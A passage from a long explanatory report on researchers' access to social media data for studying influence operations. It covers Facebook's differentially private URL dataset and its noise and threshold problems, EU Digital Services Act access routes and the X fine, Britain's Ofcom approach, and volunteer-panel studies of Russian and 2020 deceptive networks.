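The counts carried Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The dataset's codebook lists a separate noise level for each kind of action, with a standard deviation of 10 for most. Views need more noise because people see far more links than they share. Gaussian noise has to grow with the square root of the number of actions it hides, so hiding one person's 10,000 views as effectively as a single like takes 100 times as much noise.

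The guarantee was action-level, but Facebook added enough noise to give 99% of users protection close to the stronger, person-level kind. That percentage depends on who counts as a user. Kifer and colleagues point out that adding 99 million inactive accounts to a dataset of one million real users would push every real user out of the protected 99%. Platforms with many dormant accounts could have this problem.

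Because the noise can be negative, the published counts can be too. Facebook was right to leave the negative numbers in, since replacing them with zeros would make the totals systematically too high. The noise can also make a link appear to have more "shares without clicks" than shares overall.

Adding cells also adds their noise. Outside the United States, a link's monthly total in one country combines 21 cells, one for each combination of seven age categories and three gender categories. If the noise in each cell has a standard deviation of 10, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 46. A true total of 200 could easily come out as 130 or 270.

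### Correcting for the noise

Noise that averages to zero biases most analyses, even in a large dataset. Suppose a researcher studies how comments on a link rise with its shares. Across links, shares have a variance of 400, and the covariance between shares and comments is 800. The regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance, 800/400 = 2, so each extra share goes with two more comments.

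Adding noise with a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10) to the shares raises the variance of the published shares to 500. The noise is unrelated to comments, so the covariance stays at 800. The slope becomes 800/500 = 1.6, or 0.8 of its true value. More data won't fix this "attenuation", because the estimate will only get closer to 1.6.

When a regression includes several variables, noise can even give an estimated effect the wrong sign. Suppose comments rise by 1 with each extra share and fall by 0.2 with each point on a scale of how sensational the headline is. Both variables have a variance of 400, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If the shares get the same noise as before, the regression gives 0.59 for shares and +0.13 for sensational headlines, instead of 1 and -0.2. Sensational headlines appear to increase comments because they tend to occur with high shares, so the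 regression credits them with part of the effect of shares.

Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, adapted older methods for measurement error to this problem. Differential privacy has an advantage over ordinary measurement error because the company can publish exactly how much noise it added without weakening the privacy guarantee. In the simple example, the researcher subtracts the known noise variance and gets 800/(500 − 100) = 2, the true slope. They also wrote R software for the correction, and Facebook produced a Python version.

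The corrected estimates are more uncertain. King and Persily compare using the corrected data to working with a large sample instead of the whole dataset, which social scientists are used to doing. The comparison is fair where the counts are large, but if the true variance were only 4, the same noise would shrink the slope to 4/104 of its value. The correction would then have to multiply the estimate by 26, which would also multiply its chance error by 26.

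### What researchers could do with it

For big news sites, the dataset worked reasonably well. *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem* (2021) used it to estimate the popularity of news sources and judged the noise low enough for reliable results. *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) studied 130,448 widely shared links and found that sources with higher credibility scores got more views for the same number of shares.

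*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,231 news sites in the United States over four years. It found two periods in which the ideological gap between what liberals and conservatives read widened and the quality of the news fell, and it linked both to changes in Facebook's feed. Advocates of aggregates have this kind of pattern in mind, and the researchers didn't need to know what any individual had read to find it.

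The study drew its sites from the 1% of domains with the most views, which together accounted for over 77% of all views, because data from less active domains was too noisy to be useful. That is fine for studying national news habits, but it would probably exclude a website that a contractor set up last week.

### The threshold did more damage than the noise

The requirement of about 100 public shares was meant to keep private links, such as someone's photo album, away from researchers. It attracted less attention than the noise, but it distorted the basic statistics. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Research note*, compared Facebook's dataset with Nielsen's records of web visits by a panel of desktop users. In December 2018, fake news made up 2.5% of the panel's clicks from Facebook and 10% of clicks in the dataset.

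People share fake news publicly more often than other things they click on, so more of it passes the dataset's threshold for public shares. About 84% of the panel's fake-news links were in Facebook's dataset, compared with 50% of its other news links and 23% of everything else. Advertisements and disinformation that spreads mainly through paid promotion often get many clicks but few public shares, so they are hard to study with this data.

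Allen and colleagues suggest either removing the threshold and relying on differential privacy alone, or publishing only the domain of rarely shared links. Lowering the threshold might not help much, since the largest change in their data came between zero public shares and one.

The threshold also distorts comparisons over time. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* examined 46 countries and found that sharing rose and fell in nearly the same way even in very different ones. It attributes this to changes in Facebook's feed that made links more or less likely to reach 100 shares. An apparent surge at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic was largely the end of a rise that had begun in mid-2019. A change in the feed could likewise be mistaken for a sudden burst of propaganda in these totals.

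### The missing half of American users

In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the American data it had given misinformation researchers left out everyone whose political leanings it couldn't detect, roughly half of its US users (Alba, 2021, *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, The New York Times). Facebook told the researchers that the data for other countries did not appear to be inaccurate.

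The missing people were less active than the rest, but their activity was not negligible. *Cracking Open the News Feed* (Guess, Aslett and colleagues, 2021) reports that the flawed version contained 77.3% of shares and 59.1% of views. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner added a note to *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* that their results covered only half of US users. Business Insider's *Facebook admits it messed up again* (2021) quotes a researcher as saying "we shouldn't have trusted Facebook so much".

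Facebook supplied corrected data, and Allen and colleagues repeated their comparison in an addendum to their research note (2022). The share of clicks on fake news fell from 10% to 7%, so the error had made Facebook look worse than it was. The corrected dataset still overstated the share about threefold, down from fourfold. Restricting the Nielsen panel to links in the dataset also gave 7%, which makes it even more likely that the threshold caused the remaining gap.

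Aggregate data makes mistakes like this hard to notice, although the noise did not cause this one. Fraxanet and colleagues point out that the dataset doesn't show how many different people its counts represent. Differential privacy limits what researchers can learn about users, but it doesn't ensure that the company counted the right ones. Allen and colleagues could check how the mistake affected their results because they had independent panel data.

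### The critics

Francis's main complaint is that the project misjudged the balance between the harm of someone re-identifying people in the data and the harm of research not being done. He asked the twelve teams that had grants about the first release. Four replied, and essentially none could do the research they had proposed.

He also argues that the original plan was safe enough. It grouped people by state, while census offices publish data on far smaller areas. Only a few approved academics would have had access, and only on Facebook's own systems. He adds that a large ε means only that safety can't be proved mathematically, not that the data is unsafe. The US Census Bureau attacked its own published data to show the danger of exact totals, but by his account any single re-identification was probably wrong.

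The best reply is that nobody can take back released data, so a weakness discovered later will affect everyone in it. Francis has first-hand experience of this. He co-founded Aircloak, a company with a rival method of anonymisation, and one of the inventors of differential privacy successfully attacked an earlier version of that method. The other side has interests too, since Facebook retained as advisers most of the specialists who wrote the *Guidelines*, although the specialists kept full editorial control.

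Francis was right about the first release, but a month after he wrote, the second release restored ages, genders and months and cut the noise for most actions from 200 to 10. In the title of his next post, he conceded that differential privacy was "not a complete disaster".

Some researchers in the program went further and accused Facebook of using privacy as an excuse to withhold data. CrowdTangle, another Facebook tool, showed exact counts for public posts and led users to the names of people who had reacted to them. The dataset began in January 2017, too late to cover the 2016 US election or the Brexit referendum. The researchers also asked why Facebook needed a threshold as well as noise if the noise guaranteed privacy.

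They also objected that Facebook counted each user only once per link and type of action. This made it easier to limit one person's effect on the data, but it hid hyperactive accounts, which matter especially in influence operations. In the tap-water case, if every post contained the same link, the contractor's 7,000 posts would appear as about 200 shares before Facebook added noise.

This criticism is partly convincing, since it makes little sense to hide how many people publicly shared a link when another tool from the same company shows that number. Views and clicks are different because people don't expect anyone to see what they read. An exact count of one could also expose someone in a small group, even without a name. None of this proves that Facebook wanted to obstruct research. King and Persily blame the company's fear of regulators and the need to build a data-sharing system from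 scratch, which would explain most of what happened.

### What became of the dataset

To use the data, researchers had to get approval from Social Science One, and their universities had to sign a contract that Social Science One's *Request for Proposals* describes as "strictly non-negotiable" unless part of it was illegal where they worked. Most of the tables could not leave Facebook's systems. Meta's *Policy guide* bars researchers from giving the raw data to anyone outside their project who has not signed, so a sceptical reader can't simply download it and repeat an analysis.

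Researchers also asked for basic descriptive statistics, such as the spread of each variable in each country. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* explains that the company could not meet all these requests because differential privacy imposes a privacy budget, which limits the number of queries. Meta offered instead to look into releasing a few generally useful statistics. The limit is frustrating for people who want to understand a dataset before they test anything on it.

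The FAQ says the dataset will be updated every January and July, but Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue*, last updated in November 2025, still lists October 31, 2022 as the data's end date. The dataset is therefore useful for historical research but not for detecting current operations.

The catalogue lists no newer differentially private dataset, and no other large platform appears to have released a comparable one in 2025 or 2026. Meta's pilot program on the well-being of young Instagram users instead gives selected researchers access, in a secure environment, to data on individual users who have agreed to take part.

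## The case for giving vetted researchers legal access

Facebook released its URLs dataset voluntarily, chose the noise and the threshold, and decided when to stop adding new data. Supporters of legal access object to this control more than to the particular noise level or threshold. A company that decides what outsiders may measure becomes the only judge of manipulation on its own service, and it has obvious reasons to prefer a low figure. Supporters want the law to require platforms to open non-public records to a small number of researchers. A regulator would first vet the researchers, who would have to keep the data secure, use it only for one stated project and publish their findings.

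Supporters of legal access think the alternatives are worse. Publishing account-level data for everyone would expose bystanders, and nobody could undo the release. Keeping all the data inside the platform makes mistakes hard to catch, as happened when a Facebook dataset left out half of its American users. Legal access would still let strangers read some bystanders' records, but only a few researchers would have it, and a regulator would know who they were and why they were looking.

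Demand for a legal right of access grew as platforms cut back voluntary access. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, though anyone who paid at least $5,000 a month could still get much of what academics had lost. Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts, in 2024. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing mismatch between the demand for independent evidence and what researchers can obtain.

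### Three routes into a platform's data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It provides three routes to their data, which differ in who can apply and who is in charge.

| Route | Who can ask | What they can get | Who decides | In the tap-water case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40(1) | The regulator in the platform's home country, or the European Commission | Data needed to check whether the platform obeys the DSA | The regulator or the Commission | Records of what the platform did about the operation |
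| Article 40(4) | Researchers at universities and other research organisations | Non-public data needed for a stated project | The regulator in the platform's home country | Coded login records, and how many people saw the claim |
| Article 40(12) | Researchers, including those at non-profits | Data that anyone can see on the service | The platform, at first | The 7,000 posts, with times, links and account names |

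*Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*, a notice from Bulgaria's communications regulator (CRC), describes the first route as access to data necessary for monitoring compliance with the Act. This supervisory access doesn't help universities, and a public authority that has it needs limits of its own.

The other two routes are for research on "systemic risks" in the EU. The Act's list of these includes negative effects on public debate, elections and public health, so a false scare about a city's water would probably qualify. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that platforms must provide public data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. To get non-public data, researchers must pass further tests and apply through a regulator.

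The Commission keeps expanding the list of services, and in August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which it listed as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In principle, researchers can now ask OpenAI for data too, but nobody seems to have tested whether they could get the prompts of a contractor who ordered 200 versions of a post about tap water.

### One application and why it failed

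*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) is a candid account of an application for TikTok data by two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities. They wanted to study paid influencers and political live streams on the platform, which seemed to have unfairly helped some candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably supply, and for non-public data, including content that users had reported and the company's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

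They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened and a day before the delegated act, which sets the detailed rules for this route, took effect. Researchers can apply to the regulator in their own country or the one in the platform's home country, and the team chose the Dutch regulator. According to ACM's *Access to platform data for vetted researchers under the DSA*, the Dutch regulator makes an initial assessment and forwards it if the platform is based elsewhere. TikTok's European base is in Ireland, so the decision belonged to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion, and Irish law governed the procedure.

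The regulator deciding an application has 80 working days to approve or refuse it, though it can extend the deadline if it gives reasons. The team received its refusal on 19 February 2026, having failed five of the seven tests listed in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

| What applicants have to show | Result for the Dutch team |
|---|---|
| They belong to a research organisation | Failed |
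| They are independent of commercial interests | Failed, too little explanation |
| They have disclosed who funds the research | Passed |
| They can keep the data secure and confidential | Failed, insufficient proof |
| They need this data, for this period | Failed, insufficient justification |
| The research concerns systemic risks in the EU or measures against them | Passed |
| They will publish the results free of charge | Failed, unclear what they could publish without exposing personal data |

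The first failure was a formality. All three researchers worked full-time at universities, but their documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages the Irish regulator reads. The other failures are harder to dismiss because they concerned security and necessity, the tests that make this route safer than handing researchers the data. The team had used the same security and data management plans that had satisfied funders, but the regulator wanted more.

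Goanta and Iamnitchi put little blame on the regulator. They conclude that an application is a legal procedure that someone could later challenge in court, and that universities should treat it as their own rather than the researcher's. It needs the university's data protection officer, security staff and lawyers from the start. They add that, as citizens, they would be disappointed if such sensitive data came without strict safeguards. This is fair, but it favours large universities that have such staff to spare.

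The necessity test could be especially awkward for research on influence operations, which depends on comparing suspects with many ordinary accounts. A regulator might reasonably ask why a project about a few thousand fake accounts needs data on several hundred thousand real people. Applicants have a good answer, but they must persuade a lawyer who may be unfamiliar with null models. They could make this easier by requesting a random sample of ordinary accounts, with codes in place of names, instead of data on everyone who discussed the topic.

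### What happens after approval

If the Irish regulator had approved the project, it would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request" naming the data and the conditions of access. It would also have published an overview of the request so the public could see who was getting which data.

The platform can ask for changes, arguing, for example, that the data doesn't exist or that encryption prevents it from reading the data. Commercial secrecy is not an automatic ground for refusal, though it can justify tighter security. If the two sides disagree, the platform can propose mediation, but the regulator doesn't have to take part, can end the process if it takes too long, and still makes the decision.

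The regulator also decides how the researchers get the data. The platform may send them a copy of less sensitive material. They may have to analyze more sensitive material inside a secure processing environment, a closed computer system run by the platform or a third party, without receiving a copy. In the tap-water case, they could count how many of the suspicious accounts shared a phone, using codes for both accounts and phones, and take away only the total.

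In this arrangement, an outsider does the calculation and the output is aggregate, which removes one of the main drawbacks of leaving detection to platforms. A researcher working inside such a system would have had a better chance of noticing Facebook's missing users than one who saw only totals.

A platform that runs the system researchers use to study its data could, in theory, watch what its critics look up. TikTok's *Vetted researcher data access* suggests two ways to deliver data, the company's own Virtual Compute Environment and Dropbox. The Virtual Compute Environment keeps the data under TikTok's control, while Dropbox presumably gives researchers a copy, which protects users less. A third party would be a better host, especially for studying manipulation that spans several platforms. Researchers have to apply separately for each platform, and if each one keeps its data in its own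 system, they can't compare accounts across platforms.

Applicants who want personal data also have to comply with the EU's general data protection law, which usually means assessing in advance how the project could harm the people in the data. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, an analysis by the Irish law firm Matheson, notes that the regulator will monitor whether researchers keep to the terms of their approval and that it can withdraw access at any time.

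These safeguards make results harder to check. Other scientists can't repeat an analysis if the original team isn't allowed to share its data. Goanta and Iamnitchi think the most sensitive projects may need new forms of peer review. One remedy would be to let a second vetted team into the same secure environment to test the first team's conclusions.

The procedure is also too slow to catch an operation in progress. The tap-water campaign lasts a week. If a researcher applied for the login records on the day it ended, the regulator's decision could arrive 16 weeks later, and the platform could still ask for changes after that. Access to non-public data is better suited to finding out afterwards what happened and whether the platform handled it well.

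### No approvals after almost a year

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and the main topics were illegal content, transparency in advertising and AI features. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that a Commission official told her no researcher had yet obtained access, but that regulators were getting closer to granting it.

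Regulators had still approved no applications by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Weller works at GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants. She said regulators go through several rounds of questions with researchers before they even consider approval. It isn't clear how many applications they have refused besides the Dutch one.

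The most carefully designed route produced no data in its first ten and a half months. Some delay is understandable, because the first applicants wrote their proposals before much of the official guidance existed, and one Irish authority handles most of the large platforms. But supporters of legal access can't yet cite any finding about manipulation that came from this route, and their claim that it protects bystanders well is also untested.

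### The fine against X

Access to public data under Article 40(12) has a longer record because that rule has applied since 2023. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines the decision, and was written after Republicans in the US Congress published a partly redacted copy.

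For five months after the rule took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. The company mentioned only three employees who worked on them, all part-time. It often asked applicants for more information on one point and then rejected them on another. It also rejected researchers who had no institution behind them or were based outside the EU, although the rule doesn't require researchers to have an institution or be based in the EU. Its terms of service also banned scraping, or using software to copy what a website displays.

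X argued that systemic risks had to come from how its service was built, not from how bad actors used it, which would have excluded most research on influence operations. It also wanted projects to concern only the EU. The Commission rejected both points. A researcher may collect posts about elections around the world to understand how someone might target a European one.

The Commission told X to give qualified researchers free access and to stop forbidding them to scrape. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan for doing so and gave the company six months to comply, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026), so the deadline falls in January 2027.

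X is challenging the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the case on X's side. The Republicans who published the decision called it a secret censorship decision, but that description is wrong for the part on data access. As Marsh and Seiling point out, the researchers wanted data that X already showed to the public and sold to customers, and giving it to them does not remove anyone's post.

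A better objection concerns privacy. On the Commission's reading, qualified researchers may scrape public posts without asking anyone first. They have to be able to protect the data, but no regulator checks this in advance, and the platform may not check it until it has noticed and blocked them. Most coordination detectors use public posts, which can also expose people's politics. The data that researchers are most likely to collect in bulk therefore gets much lighter checks than login records and viewing histories, which are covered by the strict vetting.

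Requiring a regulator's approval for every collection of public posts would be a poor solution, given the problems with the other access route. Limiting how long researchers may keep the posts, and requiring them to replace names with codes early, would hinder them much less. Codes protect public posts only weakly, but they would stop people from casually browsing the data by name.

### Meta and TikTok

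In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer. If a final decision confirms it, the Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Meta settled a different part of its case on 30 November 2026 by promising to make it easier for users to report illegal content and contest the removal of their own posts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, notes that the findings on researcher access remain unresolved. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, adds that the Commission is still investigating whether Meta lacks an effective tool for outsiders to follow public debate and elections in real time. CrowdTangle used to do roughly that job. The Commission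 told her that Meta had not yet offered solid enough commitments on these points.

Bruns reports that TikTok approved about three quarters of the applications it received for public data, while X rejected about three quarters. But TikTok's approval rate overstates its openness, because the data it provides can be incomplete. Goanta and Iamnitchi call its research interface "mysteriously incomplete and buggy", and the interface left the German study of TikTok coordination short of transcripts.

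### What counts as data

A researcher with an approved project can still get very little, depending on what counts as "data". The DSA and its delegated act define personal data, by reference to privacy law, but not data in general. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) treats "data" as a word whose meaning is open enough for rival groups to fight over, and argues that platforms use the lack of a general definition to narrow it to aggregated, anonymous and numerical datasets that they have defined in advance.

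Annabell compared the legal texts with ten submissions that platforms and their representatives made while the Commission was drafting the delegated act. These covered 15 of the 25 services then subject to the rules. She also examined the catalogues of available data platforms have published since November 2025. The delegated act suggests a broad meaning of "data", with examples such as profile data, records of what users engaged with, results of product experiments and internal documents. Most catalogues are narrower. Meta and Google mainly link to datasets and interfaces that already existed, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu list mostly numerical measures. The fashion retailer Zalando offers the widest range, including experiments and documents on content moderation, which suggests that a fuller catalogue is feasible.

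In their submissions, Amazon and Booking.com wanted "data" to mean only raw numerical datasets, which would exclude internal documents. X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta objected to having to create new data, for example by building systems to record what it doesn't already record.

Meta's point is reasonable taken alone, because a law on access shouldn't let any researcher order new surveillance of users. The problem arises when it is combined with X's. If platforms don't have to hand over raw records or produce new tables from them, researchers can get only the statistics that platforms already chose to compile. In the tap-water case, they would get neither a list of accounts that share a phone nor the login records needed to make one. Vetted researchers would go through a long application and still face the same limits as readers of published totals.

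The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says that platforms' data catalogues don't have to be complete and don't legally limit what researchers can request. In practice, it is hard to justify requesting a table when you have to guess that it exists. Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial, and advised researchers to think about what platforms must be recording behind the scenes.

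Platforms defend narrow definitions mostly by citing privacy and security. During the consultation, they argued that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it negligently, and Meta questioned researchers' competence. There is precedent for their concern, since Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data from an academic who had collected it through an app.

Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell this data to customers. That is a strong reply to X, which offered researchers roughly what it sold to anyone for $5,000 a month. It is weaker for viewing histories and login records, where a leak could do real damage. But the delegated act already provides secure environments, security tests and the power to withdraw access for those records. Cambridge Analytica's supplier faced nothing comparable. The risk of a leak is a good reason for such controls, but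 a weak reason to offer researchers only totals.

### Britain starts with the regulator

Britain has so far relied more on its regulator's power to demand information than on a route for researchers. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom demanded figures from platforms on users' exposure to harmful content. Meta, TikTok and X are challenging the demands, which X called "the most burdensome" it had received from any regulator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*). Ofcom's approach resembles the first route under Article 40. If the demands stand, platforms will process individual records themselves and send Ofcom the figures, without giving outsiders any account-level data. That may be enough to track a known type of content over time. It would do little to uncover the tap-water operation, since nobody would think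 to count those posts as harmful until someone had found out who was behind them. Ofcom also depends on the companies to count correctly, unless it inspects the underlying records.

A British taskforce funded by a public research programme spent a year examining researchers' access to social media data. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) summarises its conclusion that researchers still face significant barriers in studying subjects from children's well-being to misinformation and national security. The taskforce proposes steps towards a more secure system of access.

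Meta recently agreed to new protections for American teenagers, including default time limits, and the British government expects similar ones for users in the UK. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, uses this example to argue for researcher access, asking who will be able to establish independently whether the protections work. Ofcom could demand some of the numbers, but a regulator asks about the harms it already has in mind. Academics are more likely to look for something that neither Ofcom nor Meta thought to count.

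## The case for measuring what volunteers see

Regulators and vetted researchers depend on records that a platform keeps. Proponents of volunteer panels would instead collect evidence from people who agree to let researchers record what they see online. They argue that what matters to the public is how many people saw a campaign and whether it changed their minds, and that researchers can measure both with a sample. In the tap-water case, researchers would measure how many panel members had the claim on their screens, how often, and whether those people came to trust their tap water less, without examining the 200 accounts.

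A panel also gives researchers a source that the platform doesn't control, as Nielsen's panel did for Facebook's link data. Panels also capture reading, which is most of what people do online. Quintana Mathé complains in *Building a shared infrastructure to study the internet* that researchers study the "attention economy" but rarely measure attention.

### Three ways to record exposure

The most direct method is software that logs what appears on a participant's screen. The National Internet Observatory, at Northeastern University in the United States, uses a browser extension and phone apps. According to its *FAQ*, the extension can record which sites people visit and whether they are actively using the browser, and can copy selected pages and the social media posts on them. It does not record private browsing windows, so participants can use those for browsing they don't want recorded.

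The National Internet Observatory's *For Researchers* reports that about 10,000 people have taken part since November 2022 and that the active panel has 2,000 to 3,000 members. Stening's *David Lazer Discusses National Internet Observatory Project* describes an original plan for tens of thousands of volunteers, with a grant of $15.7 million. Quintana Mathé puts the average loss of volunteers at about 21% a month. At that rate, fewer than a quarter of the people who joined in April would still be there in October. The National Internet Observatory's *Beyond APIs* (2026) lists search results, time spent on web pages and chatbot conversations among the data open to researchers. In May 2026 it still listed social media data, which matters most for studying influence operations, as a future release.

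In data donation, people obtain a copy of the data a company holds about them, which they can do under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and pass it on to researchers. Six Dutch universities started a project to build shared infrastructure for this (University of Amsterdam, *Six Dutch universities start data donation project*, 2021). *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) describes Port, a program that opens the file on the participant's own device and extracts only what the study needs. Participants can review the extract and delete items before sending it.

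Donated files cover the past, so researchers can start after someone has exposed an operation, but they have to be quick. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, a German study, reports that TikTok typically supplies three months of viewing history and Instagram only seven days. TikTok's file gives just a link and a time for each video, according to *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), so researchers have to look up the video, which may be gone if the platform has removed the operation's content.

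Few people complete a donation. In the German study, 297 of 2,318 eligible people (13%) did, including 49 of 845 TikTok users. About six months later, 68% of these donors did not donate again. A larger project collected TikTok histories around Germany's 2025 election. It received 981 donations, but Bruns reports that only 688 contained a viewing history, apparently because TikTok changed its file format during the study. Britain's Smart Data Donation Service (SDDS, 2025) plans a panel of up to 10,000 people who would answer short surveys and donate data.

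The third method links surveys to social media accounts. Participants answer questions before and after a campaign and let researchers use their account names or the platform's logs. This is the best of the three for studying effects because researchers can compare changes in opinion with what each person could have seen.

### Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter

The model case concerns the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, which ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans before the 2016 presidential election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,496 Americans who gave the polling company YouGov their Twitter account details. They answered surveys between April and late October 2016, and YouGov asked them after the election how they had voted.

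The researchers listed the accounts that each respondent followed and collected all 1.2 billion posts and retweets those accounts had made in the eight months before the election. They then searched these for posts by accounts that Twitter had identified as part of state-backed operations.

They found that 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. One percent of this sample is about 15 people, so the 70% figure is less precise than it sounds. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Most of the posts arrived through retweets by ordinary accounts that respondents followed. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed had about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

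To look for effects, the researchers compared each person's opinions before and after. In simplified form, their main model was

October opinion − April opinion = α + β × log(1 + number of Russian posts) + error

A positive β would mean that people with more Russian posts in their feeds moved further toward Trump's positions. The estimates for eight issues and general ideology were close to zero, as were those for polarisation.

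A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the sample was too small. The researchers also used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect larger than a chosen size. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they ruled out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, a shift of up to 6 points would still be possible.

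For voting, the model predicted that exposure had reduced Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78. The upper end of that interval is about the size of his margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, though Clinton would also have needed other states to win. The study is good evidence that the Twitter campaign didn't change large numbers of votes, but it can't exclude a small effect, or a strong effect on a few people.

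It also couldn't show which posts people read, or detect Russian accounts that Twitter had missed. It did not cover other platforms or the hacking of political figures' emails. And nobody assigned the Russian posts at random, so the people who received many of them may have differed from other users in ways that hid an effect or looked like one.

The design also cannot detect any effect that reached everyone. If news coverage of Russian interference made Americans trust elections less, people with no Russian posts in their feeds would have lost trust too, and comparing them with heavily exposed people would show no difference. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded.

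### A larger study with real views

*How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had better data on exposure. The study, a collaboration with Meta, counted a Facebook post as viewed if it was visible on screen for more than a quarter of a second. It covered 49 deceptive networks that Meta had removed, some political and some run for profit. Exposure was again concentrated, with 1% of active users accounting for 55% of the views on Facebook and 96% on Instagram.

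To measure effects, the researchers studied 72,962 people who had agreed to take surveys and share their activity. They had decided in advance to analyse only networks that at least 500 participants had seen in a six-week period before the election. Only two networks qualified, both run for profit, one from Kosovo and one from North Macedonia. The network with the most viewers on Facebook, which belonged to the American marketing firm Rally Forge, reached 13.4 million users but did not qualify, presumably because it did most of its posting before the six-week period.

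The apparent effect on people's ability to tell true from false information disappeared, but the researchers warn that this isn't evidence that the networks had no effect, because differences they hadn't measured could easily change the result. So even a panel about 50 times the size of the 2016 sample couldn't settle whether the networks changed anyone's mind.

The study took its figures for reach from Meta's totals for about 250 million adult users, not from the volunteers. Those totals have no sampling error, but outsiders can't check them. The researchers needed volunteers only to connect exposure with opinions. This division seems sensible, since a platform can count viewers far better than a panel can but lacks data on what they believe.

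### Three people in a panel of 3,000

If 0.1% of a platform's users saw a campaign, a random panel of 3,000 users would include three of them on average. The chance that it would include none is (1 − 0.001)^3,000, or about 5%.

Finding three exposed people in the panel isn't much better. The 95% confidence interval for the share of all users who saw the campaign then runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%, which is between 10,000 and 146,000 people on a platform with 50 million users. To reduce the typical error to 10% of the estimate, the panel would need about 100 exposed members, and therefore about 100,000 members in total.

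Total views are even harder to estimate when a few people account for most of them. Suppose 50,000 of the 50 million users saw the campaign, and 500 of them account for 70% of the views. Estimates from panels of 3,000 would be right on average, but almost every individual estimate would be badly wrong. A panel has only about a 3% chance of including any of the 500. If it includes none, it will typically put total views at less than a third of the true number. If it includes one, that person will represent nearly 17,000 users instead of 500, and the estimate will be more than 20 times the true number.

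Local campaigns are even harder for a national panel to detect. If the contractor's city is home to one in 500 of the country's adults, a panel of 3,000 will have about six members there. Even if a tenth of the city's residents saw the tap-water claim, there is a 53% chance that none of the six did.

A campaign too small for a panel to detect is probably too small to matter in a national election, but one that frightens a few thousand residents could matter a great deal to a city. To detect local campaigns, researchers could follow Appel and colleagues' suggestion to sample people who are likely to encounter such networks. In the tap-water case, they could ask residents to donate their viewing histories once someone had raised the alarm, as long as the platforms' exports still covered the relevant period.

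### The people who volunteer

The calculations above assume a random sample, which volunteers are not. In a study described by Zhao and colleagues, about 80% of more than 900 German Facebook users said they were willing to donate data, but only about a third of those succeeded. People who trusted researchers were more likely to donate. This is a problem for research on propaganda, because some propaganda tries to destroy trust in institutions.

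The Observatory's panel has too few of several groups:

| | Observatory panel | National benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or older | 7% | 22% |
| High school education or less | 17% | 38% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 19% |
| Liberal, to any degree | 46% | 33% |
| Conservative, to any degree | 26% | 40% |

The Facebook study had a similar problem. People aged 65 or older made up 7% of its participants but 13% of adult US Facebook users, and the networks disproportionately reached older and more conservative people. The study therefore underrepresented a group that was more likely to have seen the campaigns.

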